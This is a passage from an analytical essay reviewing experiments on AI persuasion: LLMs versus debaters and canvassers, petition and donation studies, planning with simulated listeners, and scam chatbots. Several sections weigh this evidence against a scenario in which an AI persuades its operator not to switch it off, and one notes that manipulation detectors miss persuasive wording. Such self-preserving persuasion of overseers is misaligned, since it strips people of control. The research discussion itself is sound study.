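Selection also increased the number of claims in the Llama models' conversations, but only by 1.15. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about a third of a point of the 2.3-point improvement. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as picking the fact that answered this listener's objection, or putting it more tactfully. This is the best sign in the experiments that a model's persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims it makes.

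In a smaller study, by contrast, training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. They first trained a Llama model of the same small size on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests to be persuasive. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and opinion change rose by 73 per cent. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments had no detectable additional effect.

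The two results may differ because the models had different starting points. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their trained model with one that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, so training in argument may partly have repaired its prose. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold an ordinary conversation. The pairs of arguments came from the same data as the imitation examples and added little new information. The 2026 results also warrant some caution, because texts by GPT-4 changed readers' views no more than neutral texts did, whereas a fixed message from GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 6 points in the larger experiments.

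### Size, conversation and everything at once

Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training mattered more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in the computation used for text prediction adds 1.6 points. Changing the post-training between the two releases of GPT-4o added 3.5 points, more than twice as much. The researchers found no reliable benefit from size among commercial models. Giving the model personal data about the listener added less than half a point.

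Conversation persuaded people more than a fixed message did, at least at first. In the third experiment, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points further. In the first experiment, people who talked with GPT-4o had moved 8.8 points immediately afterward, and those who read its message had moved 6.1. A follow-up a month later found shifts of 3.2 and 3.0 points, so the conversation's advantage had almost disappeared.

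To estimate what a determined campaign could do, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of language model, prompt, training and personal data. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.1, while the average conversation moved people by 9.4. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average conversation.

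### From opinions to signatures

All of these figures come from ratings on a scale. In a 2026 study of political action, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults and had language models urge them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, the treatment of pigs and voting reform. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign and press a button.

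In the first experiment, the persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition. They also gave an average of 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind it. When the researchers offered to switch money raised for that organisation to another charity, these people were 11.3 points more likely to decline. They also clicked a screen slightly more often to raise further donations, but that result depended on a single petition, about child poverty.

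The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to act. All of them worked.

- A mixture, in which the model could draw on any of the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.
- Implementation intentions, which means getting people to plan when, where and how they will act, raised it by 21.2.
- Commitment escalation, which leads people from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge, raised it by 20.6.
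- Information about the issue came last, at 16.2.
- The other four fell in between. They were emotional appeals, casting the listener as someone who acts on their values, anticipated regret, and evidence that individual actions make a difference.

Commitment escalation is related to the foot-in-the-door technique, so in this experiment a technique from psychology did better than information. Commitment escalation's lead over most of the other strategies is too small to mean much, with only about a thousand people in each group. The low rank of information matters more, because information was among the best strategies for changing opinions in the same experiment. In the first experiment, too, a prompt for information about the issue changed support for the petitions much more than other prompts did, but had about the same effect on signing (12 points against 13).

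Participants' ratings of how much they had learned show the same difference between opinions and signing. Across the experimental conditions, those ratings correlated with the effect on opinions at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. Their correlations with the effect on signing were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers' explanation is that changing people's minds differs from mobilising supporters. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Facts about pig farming may soften someone's doubts about reform without getting them to sign. A person who already favours reform may learn nothing new but sign because they were asked to do it now. A check suggested that the split did not arise just because supporters had no room left to move up the opinion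 scale.

The lack of correlation between effects on opinion and effects on action is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the quantities hardly varies. The direct comparison between information and the other strategies does not have this problem. It is also relevant to the person who can switch the system off, who may already be well disposed towards it and need only a little prompting to leave it running. In that case, experiments on opinions could be a poor guide to which technique would work. However, signing a petition is a small act, and nobody in the study risked a job by doing it.

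### Is supplying facts a technique?

These experiments support the first premise, that a language model can learn persuasive technique from text, fairly well. Large models shifted opinions with no special training in persuasion, and a paragraph of instructions was enough to make them argue like a debater or listen like a canvasser. But in the experiments on attitudes, most of the named techniques worked no better than simply asking the model to persuade, and supplying claims worked better than any of them.

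The success of the information prompt only partly supports Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. He did count argument among the three means of persuasion, and the debate prompt, the closest of the eight to what a Roman advocate did, also beat the plain one. But the enthymeme relies on what the audience already believes, and part of its merit is that it is short. The information prompt asked for facts that the listener did not know, and the models supplied many of them. Aristotle placed witnesses and documents outside the art because a speaker only uses them and doesn't have to invent them. A model that recites hospital waiting times is doing something closer to calling witnesses, and it can supply a great many such facts.

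The facts may also work through what Aristotle called character. Anyone who produces two dozen statistics in nine minutes appears to know the subject, and Socrates accused Gorgias of teaching people to appear knowledgeable to those who are not. El-Sayed and colleagues define the use of relevant facts as rational persuasion, but listeners can hardly scrutinise claims that arrive at that rate. The scale doesn't distinguish people persuaded by the quality of the evidence from people persuaded by its quantity.

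## Does AI now out-persuade skilled humans?

Most experiments so far have compared AI persuasion with no persuasion, or one AI system with another. Campaigns and charities already pay people to persuade, and before 2026 it was unclear whether AI was any better at it than those people.

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with eight American political consultants. Both wrote short messages for and against positions on vaccine mandates, deportation and election-rigging, and 4,955 people took part. GPT-4 was 2 to 3 points more persuasive on average, but it clearly did better only on right-wing arguments, such as the argument that American elections are rigged. On left-wing arguments, GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive. All eight consultants were Democrats, so GPT-4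 may have done better mainly because people argue badly for things they don't believe.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) removed some of that doubt with quiz questions and payment for results. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Their human partners earned money by getting them to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 68 per cent of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a partner and 60 per cent of the time with a human. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (46 per cent against 35) than for right ones (89 against 85). A second model, DeepSeek v3, did significantly better than humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

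Claude's lead also shrank by about a point per question, from about 13 points on the first, apparently because people grew wary once they had caught Claude arguing for something false.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was 0.02 of a standard deviation, which is practically zero, but results varied widely between studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes most of that variation to the model, the topic and whether there was a real conversation, and says this is why newer models are pulling ahead. The pooled data are too limited to support that. In the same analysis, GPT-3 came out as more persuasive than its successor GPT-4, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that they were fitting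 several factors to only twelve comparisons. Five of the twelve used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average is also a poor guide to the models of 2026.

### The human side

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against much stronger opponents in their 2026 contests. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. Three experiments measured opinions on British policy and the fourth measured donations. Listeners did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the opinion experiments, the AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiments.

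The researchers tried hard to get the humans to perform well. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay and bonuses | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | £24, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
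| 56 elite debaters | £30, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament started with 1,154 online workers and ran for four rounds over three weeks. About the top tenth went on to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions by voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group had to argue the same ten. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They did about as well as the tournament winners, who were amateurs. Much of what canvassers know is presumably hard to use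 when typing.

The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, in case the average hid a few exceptional persuaders. The best human, a debater who had received extra coaching, moved people 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. These estimates are cautious because the method pulls each person towards the group average, and most people had only ten or twenty conversations. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were higher than AI's by a nominally significant margin, but we would expect about sixteen by chance alone.

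AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

The humans' choice of technique does not explain why they lost, either. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions rather than facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

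### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The researchers then tried to close the gap from both ends. They invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own conversations, see how far each had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

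It helped only a little, if at all. The debaters wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the coached group still trailed AI by 4.1 points. (Measured against the AI in their original experiment alone, the uncoached debaters had trailed by 6.0. The smaller figure in the table comes from pooling the AI results of all three opinion experiments.)

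Slowing the AI down worked much better. In the original contest, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. For the new contest, the researchers made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds and keep their replies to about 55 words on average. Because models are bad at hitting an exact word count, the researchers adjusted the requested length every day to bring the running average close to that target.

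The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (uncertainty interval −1.7 to +1.6). At full speed, the AI did 4.2 points better than the slowed version.

| In the coaching experiment | Words per reply | Seconds before replying | Exchanges per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 |
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 | 6.5 |

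Multiplying these averages suggests that AI at full speed wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, compared with about 280 for a coached debater. The AI could therefore make its case, answer the listener's objection and add four more arguments in the time a debater took to type one paragraph.

### What the extra words contribute

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead to how much it can write in the time available, and specifically to the number of claims this allows. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

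Three other findings fit this explanation. When the AI slowed down, listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness among 13 conditions, each a group of humans or a version of the AI. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, AI no longer had a significant advantage over humans.

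The 89 per cent figure describes averages over hundreds of conversations, which fit a line far better than single conversations do. The line also uses a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 has about the same effect as going from 20 to 40. This agrees with the diminishing returns in the earlier experiments.

The number of claims can't explain everything, however. The debaters' 54 per cent increase was only 1.6 claims, which implies that they went from about three per conversation to between four and five. Yet they tied with a slowed AI that made more than twice as many. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim, but the AI at full speed more than made up for this by making more claims.

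It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Suppose an AI gives a listener 37 reasons to support a charge on city traffic. Each reason might move her slightly. Or only one might persuade her, such as a claim about asthma near main roads, because her son has asthma. Or she might not weigh any of them, and conclude that a position with so many reasons behind it must be sound. The first two would be rational persuasion if the claims were true, but the third is a mental shortcut, known in the elaboration likelihood model as the peripheral route. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the effect, since the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did.

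The researchers didn't test speed and length separately either, so the results don't show whether an AI that sent 294 words after a 90-second wait would have kept most of its lead or lost it. The fast AI may also have left people less time to think of objections.

Liu and colleagues had suggested a different reason for AI's lead. In their quiz, Claude used more words expressing total conviction, such as "completely", and this seemed to explain part of its success. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer such words than the humans did. The amount of text could also have mattered in the quiz, because Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question and its human rivals wrote 14.

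### Asking for money

The petition experiments showed that opinions and actions can respond to different techniques, so the researchers also compared how well AI and human canvassers raised donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants talked with either a canvasser or the AI, typically for ten minutes, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

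The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more. The researchers describe AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

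Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the researchers overstate this result because giving away part of a pound may have little in common with making a real donation. The firm's own record supports the objection. Its Save the Children donors gave an average of about £36.50 of their own money, while the people in the experiment were deciding what to do with a pound they had just received. The canvassers' task resembled their job but left out the hard part, which is persuading strangers to give up money they will miss.

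Listeners also rated the AI higher than the professional canvassers on every measure of how their partner had persuaded them. The gap was largest for help with planning when and how to give, although the AI's instructions were about the effect of donations. People who have just been convinced may give their partner high marks for everything, so we can learn little from these ratings about which technique worked. The ratings do suggest that a machine can seem warm, since listeners found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

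### Five to ten months later

Among the 2,782 people who rated their views again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, so AI was still ahead by 1.5 points.

The surviving effect is small, but it makes it less likely that people in the original results were only being polite to the researchers or clicking without thinking, since neither would explain such a lasting difference. Psychologists would also expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster, and a flood of claims leaves little time for thought, but AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans' did. However, the human effect was so close to zero that nobody can say with much confidence which side kept the larger share of its original effect.

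The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the conversations. People received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children, but neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the comparison group. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and the results do not rule out a small effect in either direction.

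### How far the lead extends

All the conversations took place in writing between strangers, and the listeners were online volunteers earning about £12 an hour. Many took part several times, although AI also led in their first sessions. A doctor messaging a patient, or someone messaging a friend, has a kind of trust that none of the human persuaders had. Humans might also do better in speech than in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that speech would help much, because earlier experiments found video only slightly more persuasive than text, but those experiments did not have people compete with AI. The researchers also never tested experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

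In the contest, nobody could copy and paste, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The ban on pasting kept AI-written text out of the human side, but it also kept out prepared answers. The debaters had spent hours on research that they then had to type out a sentence at a time, while a campaign worker with a folder of good paragraphs could send 300 words in a few seconds. Since throughput seems to have decided the contest, prepared text would have been worth testing. It might not have closed the gap, because pasted paragraphs would fit the listener's objection less well than the AI's replies did.

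These results are compatible with Linch's lower rating of AI persuasion outside the laboratory, which covers a much wider range of skills, including building relationships and shaping what whole groups take for granted. A system can be the best in the world at fifteen-minute typed arguments and still be mediocre at gaining people's trust over time.

The tie with the debaters is in some ways more striking evidence than the victory for the claim that a machine could use persuasion for its own ends. The victory owed more to typing speed than to cunning. With that advantage removed, an AI with no special training in persuasion still matched champion debaters who had sixteen hours of paid preparation and a coaching tool. This strongly supports the premise that language models can learn to persuade.

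Beating experts also matters less to Hinton's scenario than to a campaign manager deciding whether to hire canvassers. A machine trying to stay switched on would need to persuade only one operator once, and even the ordinary workers who came last in these contests moved strangers by almost 5 points. The operator would probably know far more about the subject than the listeners did, but knowledge gave only limited protection against AI's extra persuasiveness. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The lead among better-informed listeners contrasts with Socrates's view that an orator could outdo a doctor only before an ignorant audience.

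## What does planning add to persuasion?

AI systems beat champion debaters mainly by making more claims in the time available, which takes knowledge and speed but not much foresight. Planning, the subject of the second premise, is a separate skill. Antonius planned several steps ahead when he held back his plea for mercy until the judges were on his side.

### Persuasion as a decision problem

Researchers who build planning systems treat the listener as having a hidden state, made up of beliefs, trust and mood. Each message is an action that may change that state, and each reply is evidence about it. The persuader uses the replies to update a listener model, an estimate of what the listener believes, wants and will do next. The persuader's goal is for the conversation to end in a particular state, for example with the listener willing to give money.

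*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) sets up the problem this way, with a hidden strategy that shifts in response to what the other player does. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) leaves out the hidden state and uses the conversation so far instead.

If b is the persuader's current estimate of the listener, the value V of that position is:

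V(b) = the maximum, over possible messages m, of Σ P(r | b, m) × V(b′)

The sum runs over the listener's possible replies r, P is the probability of each reply, and b′ is the new estimate after the message and the reply. When the conversation ends, V is the chance that the listener is in the state the persuader wanted.

A persuader that looks only for the best next message ignores the last term and judges each message by how far it would move the listener by itself. It would never ask a question such as "What worries you about it?", because the question alone moves nobody. A planner will ask it when the answer could change what the planner says next.

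### A small request before a large one

Suppose a charity's chatbot wants people to sign up for a monthly donation. If it asks outright, 20 per cent agree. Alternatively, it can first ask for something small, such as a signature, which 70 per cent will give. The chatbot's listener model predicts that 35 per cent of those who sign will then agree to donate, compared with 5 per cent of those who refuse to sign. The chance of a donation is then:

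0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.26

The small request achieves nothing by itself, so a persuader without foresight would skip it. The planner makes it because it expects to gain 6 percentage points later.

Now suppose the model is wrong about one number, and only 25 per cent of the people who sign go on to donate. The same plan gives:

0.70 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.19

The chatbot would have done better to ask for a donation outright. The plan breaks even when about 26 per cent of signers donate, so a fairly small error in estimating that share is enough to turn an expected gain into a loss. Such errors are easy to make. For example, a planner that used figures from the 1966 study of Californian housewives would have overestimated the effect of the opening request in Poland in 2003, where the technique did not work.

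Asking the listener a question may help only slightly. If the chatbot thinks the two figures equally likely, making the small request first gives it an average chance of success of 22.5 per cent. If it could find out which figure applied to the listener, it would make the small request first to one type and go straight to the main request with the other, which would raise the average to 23 per cent. That half-point gain is small compared with the risk that the question might bore the listener into leaving.

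How much planning helps a machine persuade depends on how accurately it models the listener. A longer plan relies on more estimates of how the listener will respond, so there are more chances for error.

### What planners have done in games

Games suit planning because the rules are fixed and the score is clear. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so no promise is binding. In 2022, a Meta program called Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Meta's paper in *Science*, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

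In Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, one part predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations, and chose Cicero's own moves. A language model then wrote messages to fit them. Cicero considered how its messages related to the current turn, but not how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen more games and concluded that Cicero won by strategy and was still weak at persuasion and deception. Its record is good evidence that a machine can plan its moves in a game where people negotiate, but much weaker evidence that it can plan what to say to them.

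Hong and colleagues built a system that learned to steer someone without words in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. They trained it on recordings of people playing together, using reinforcement learning, a method that favours actions leading to higher scores later.

In one kitchen the human partner was better placed to deliver the soup. The system learned to put a plate down near the partner and walk away. The partner then dropped an onion and plated the soup. Nobody in the recordings had tried this. Some players had put plates down by mistake and others had picked up plates that happened to be nearby, and the system combined the two.

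A second version estimated the partner's strategy from recent moves. When tomato soup was worth double, it blocked the way to the onions until the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. The advantage disappeared when the systems were paired with a scripted cook that always fetched onions. This suggests that the advantage with human partners came from changing what those partners did.

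The plate trick is relevant to the gap in Hinton's argument because it shows that a system can work out a tactic that nobody in its training data used, as long as the data shows how people respond. Novels show only how novelists imagine people would respond. But the researchers tested this on ten people, in a game with six possible actions and a goal that the researchers had set. A conversation has vastly more possible moves and doesn't display a score.

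### Rehearsing on a simulated listener

In conversation, a planner can rehearse by having a language model play the listener. Yu and colleagues did this with dialogues in which a persuader asks for a donation to Save the Children. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also helped programs master the board game Go, and ChatGPT did all the work:

1. It suggested kinds of move, such as proposing a donation.
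2. For a chosen move, it wrote the message and then the listener's imagined reply.
3. It answered the question "Would you like to make a donation?" several times in the listener's place. The answers gave the imagined conversation a score.
4. The search then started again from the present, favouring moves that had scored well but still trying neglected ones. In the end it chose the move it had tried most often.

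The system wrote new replies when it revisited a move, because a single improbable reply could otherwise mislead every step that followed.

With five or ten simulations per turn, planning made no visible difference. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the planned reply about 51 per cent of the time. With fifty simulations, that rose to 59 per cent. Yu and colleagues then had crowdworkers talk to the chatbots, 40 to one that planned and 35 to one that didn't. People rated the planner more convincing (4.4 out of 5 against 4.1) and less manipulative. Their likelihood of donating was 0.79 with planning and 0.73 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

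The same model wrote the persuader's messages, simulated the listener and, in the first test, judged the result. This can make a planner look better than it is, even if the simulated listener is accurate on average. A search through fifty simulated conversations picks the one that looks best, which is more likely than most to contain an error in the planner's favour.

Han, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of such errors in *Ψ-Bench*. Five people wrote profiles of themselves and debated with a persuading model, which then debated with simulated listeners given the same profiles. A judge model scored the persuader's effect at 4.9 out of 9 with the people and 4.8 with the simulations, but the paired scores had a correlation of only about 0.45. The simulations matched the people on average but were a poor guide to individual conversations, although five people are too few for a firm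 conclusion.

Han and colleagues also found that stronger models kept persuading simulated listeners further over six exchanges, while weaker ones levelled off. That could reflect planning, or just a larger stock of arguments. Giving models the listener's profile raised their effect scores by 18 per cent on average. The gain might be smaller with real people, because the profile was also the simulated listener's script, and a real person's answers to a questionnaire describe them much less completely.

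### Search with real listeners

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, tested a planner on people before modern chatbots existed. The dialogues were about whether British universities should keep charging £9,000 a year. The researchers surveyed people on how much they believed each of 146 written arguments and what concerns it touched, such as student debt or fairness. Another 110 people ranked the concerns and answered personality questions, so that the system could guess a new listener's priorities from their answers to the personality questions.

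The planner ran 1,000 simulations before each reply. A simpler system picked counterarguments at random. Listeners chose their own arguments from a menu, so neither system had to understand free text.

The planner moved its 126 listeners by an average of 0.162 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the random system moved its 119 by 0.139. On a 100-point scale, those shifts would be 2.7 and 2.3 points. The planner's effect was statistically significant and the random system's was not, but this does not establish that either was better. In conversations where the system answered every objection, the random system had the larger average effect. Hadoux and colleagues call the results modest, which seems right. The planner also had a listener model that the random system lacked, so even a clearly larger effect wouldn't have shown how much of the difference came from looking ahead.

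The large British experiments of 2025 provide better evidence for a limited kind of foresight. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose each reply, which is a search one message deep, with the reward model's prediction serving as V in the formula above. The method helped the open models more than the commercial ones. It probably worked because the predictions were based on real listeners rather than simulated ones, but nobody compared it with a deeper search.

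### A listener that cannot be charmed

Most persuasion experiments cannot distinguish a system that plans from one that recites good arguments. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents MindGames, a game designed to tell them apart. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's actions in terms of what they believe and want.

The persuader must get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, making nine facts in all, and the listener doesn't know four of them. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the listener prefers C. The listener likes faster development and dislikes reduced safety, so it will switch to A if it learns that A speeds up development and C makes the technology less safe. But it will choose B if the persuader also describes B's merits, so the persuader has to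 reveal those two facts and withhold others.

The listener was a simple program that chose whatever best suited its assigned values. It answered questions truthfully but offered no other information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In half the games the persuader could see the listener's information and values, and in the other half it had to ask about them. Revealing six facts at random wins about 7.5 per cent of the time, because the chance of avoiding both facts that ruin the plan is 22 per cent and, if that happens, the chance of including both necessary facts is 34 per cent.

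When persuaders had to ask about the listener's state of mind, people won 29 per cent of the games and OpenAI's o1-preview won 18 per cent. When they were shown it, o1-preview won 78 per cent and people won 22 per cent. The model could work out which facts to reveal, but it often didn't first find out what it needed to know. It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its opening message, compared with 0.5 for people.

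A new format, in which o1-preview had to choose at each turn between asking and revealing, raised its success rate to 80 per cent, although on only 20 games. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences didn't improve its results. The model seems to have been weaker at starting an inquiry and using the answers than at the calculation itself, and a developer could build software around a model to structure the inquiry.

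In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI model, and then replaced the program with people. Some played a role with assigned values, and others followed their own views.

| Listener | Persuader can see the listener's mind? | Human persuaders' success | o3's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | No | 29% | 6% |
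| Program | Yes | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | No | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | Yes | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own views | No | 37% | 43% |
| Person with own views | Yes | 54% | 94% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program when it had to ask questions, but it persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, even though it asked them almost nothing. In the role-playing games where it wasn't told what was in the listener's mind, it asked 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, given the same facts, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2 per cent of those games.

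o3 didn't necessarily fool people, since the role-players almost never chose worse than the program would have. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its original choice, while a person might pick the one the persuader wanted as a favour. People also volunteer what they want, which saves the persuader from asking. But these explanations don't cover every case, and in some conversations o3 argued that listeners should value different things.

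The figures for people are rough. Of the completed games, Moore and colleagues discarded about half of those with role-playing and 61 per cent of those with real views, because the listener's first choice didn't fit the stated values. The 94 per cent figure comes from 18 games. o3 dates from April 2025, so we can't infer from its failure against the program what the models of late 2026 can do. The more durable finding is that a system can persuade people without planning around what they think. A stronger planner might still do better with a listener who, like the program, reveals nothing.

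### How well can a model predict a real person?

A planner needs to know how a listener will respond. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a project called PUPPET, with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to put career before quality of life, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges.

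GPT-4o had a hidden aim in some conversations but not in others. The aim might be to promote overwork, for instance, or in the benign version to encourage rest. The researchers also varied whether GPT-4o could see the participant's profile. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100.

Four language models then read each finished conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second rating. Predicted and actual change correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for roughly 15 to 21 per cent of the variation between people. Adding demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference. DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42, GPT-4o's fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and the other two hardly changed.

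The size of the errors is more discouraging for a planner. Ratings rose by 3.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. Predicting a rise of 3.3 for everybody would therefore give a typical error of about 22 points (the root mean square, which counts large misses more heavily), compared with 20 for GPT-4o and 21.9 for Llama. GPT-4o predicted too little change, while Gemini and Llama predicted too much, although only underestimation appears in the paper's abstract.

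These models also had an advantage over a planner, which has to predict the effect of a message before sending it, because they could read how the listener had responded throughout the conversation. On the other hand, the models had no training for the task, and all four are old by the standards of late 2026. A planner's task is also easier in one respect, because it only has to rank possible replies to the same person and doesn't need to predict how far that person will move.

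Shen and colleagues also tested whether manipulation detectors could be used in place of measuring belief change. They had GPT-4o apply four published methods, which look for things such as deception or manipulative tactics, to every conversation. Of the nine resulting scores, eight had no detectable relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. The detectors may still be good at recognising the kind of language they were designed to find, but manipulative language often failed to move people, and conversations without it sometimes succeeded. A planner that searched only for effect might therefore choose wording that no such detector would flag.

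Misjudging an individual matters less to a campaign than to a machine that has one person to persuade. A campaign can try two plans on thousands of people and keep the better one without understanding why any particular voter changed her mind. A system trying to persuade its operator to leave it running could not experiment like this, and a clumsy attempt might get it switched off. Planning would therefore be most valuable when the system's model of its listener has the least room for error.

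### A week of conversation, then a request

Romance scams follow long plans written by people. Scammers contact strangers, build up an attachment over weeks or months, and only then steer them into fraudulent investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had put to work as scammers. In one operation in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. They asked early on about job, family, hobbies and investment experience, and their team used the answers to decide whether to continue. One survivor said of the scripts that "we just had to copy and paste".

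The researchers then ran a seven-day experiment with 22 people. Each believed they were chatting with two people, but one was a language model imitating human texting habits. Participants trusted the model more than the human operators and complied with its requests 46 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the operators.

With 22 participants, those percentages are imprecise. The experiment compared a machine with human operators, and it suggests that a language model can carry out the slow part of the plan better than a person can. It leaves open how much the waiting contributed, because it did not compare a request made after a week with the same request made on the first day.

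The scammers' playbook also shows that a system can take part in a long deception without being good at planning, because a criminal can supply the plan. A machine pursuing its own ends would have to do the planning itself. But it might need less planning than a scammer does, since an AI system that has helped the same operator every day for months has already earned some trust by doing its job.

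## How much does personal data add?

An assistant that has helped the same person for months has earned some trust and gathered a lot of information about that person. The third premise of the claim is that such information makes a machine more persuasive. Hinton has cited studies in which AI beat human persuaders when both could see the listener's Facebook page. Most experiments have found a smaller benefit from personal data than those studies suggest, and several have found none. But most of these experiments gave the machine only a few facts about each listener.

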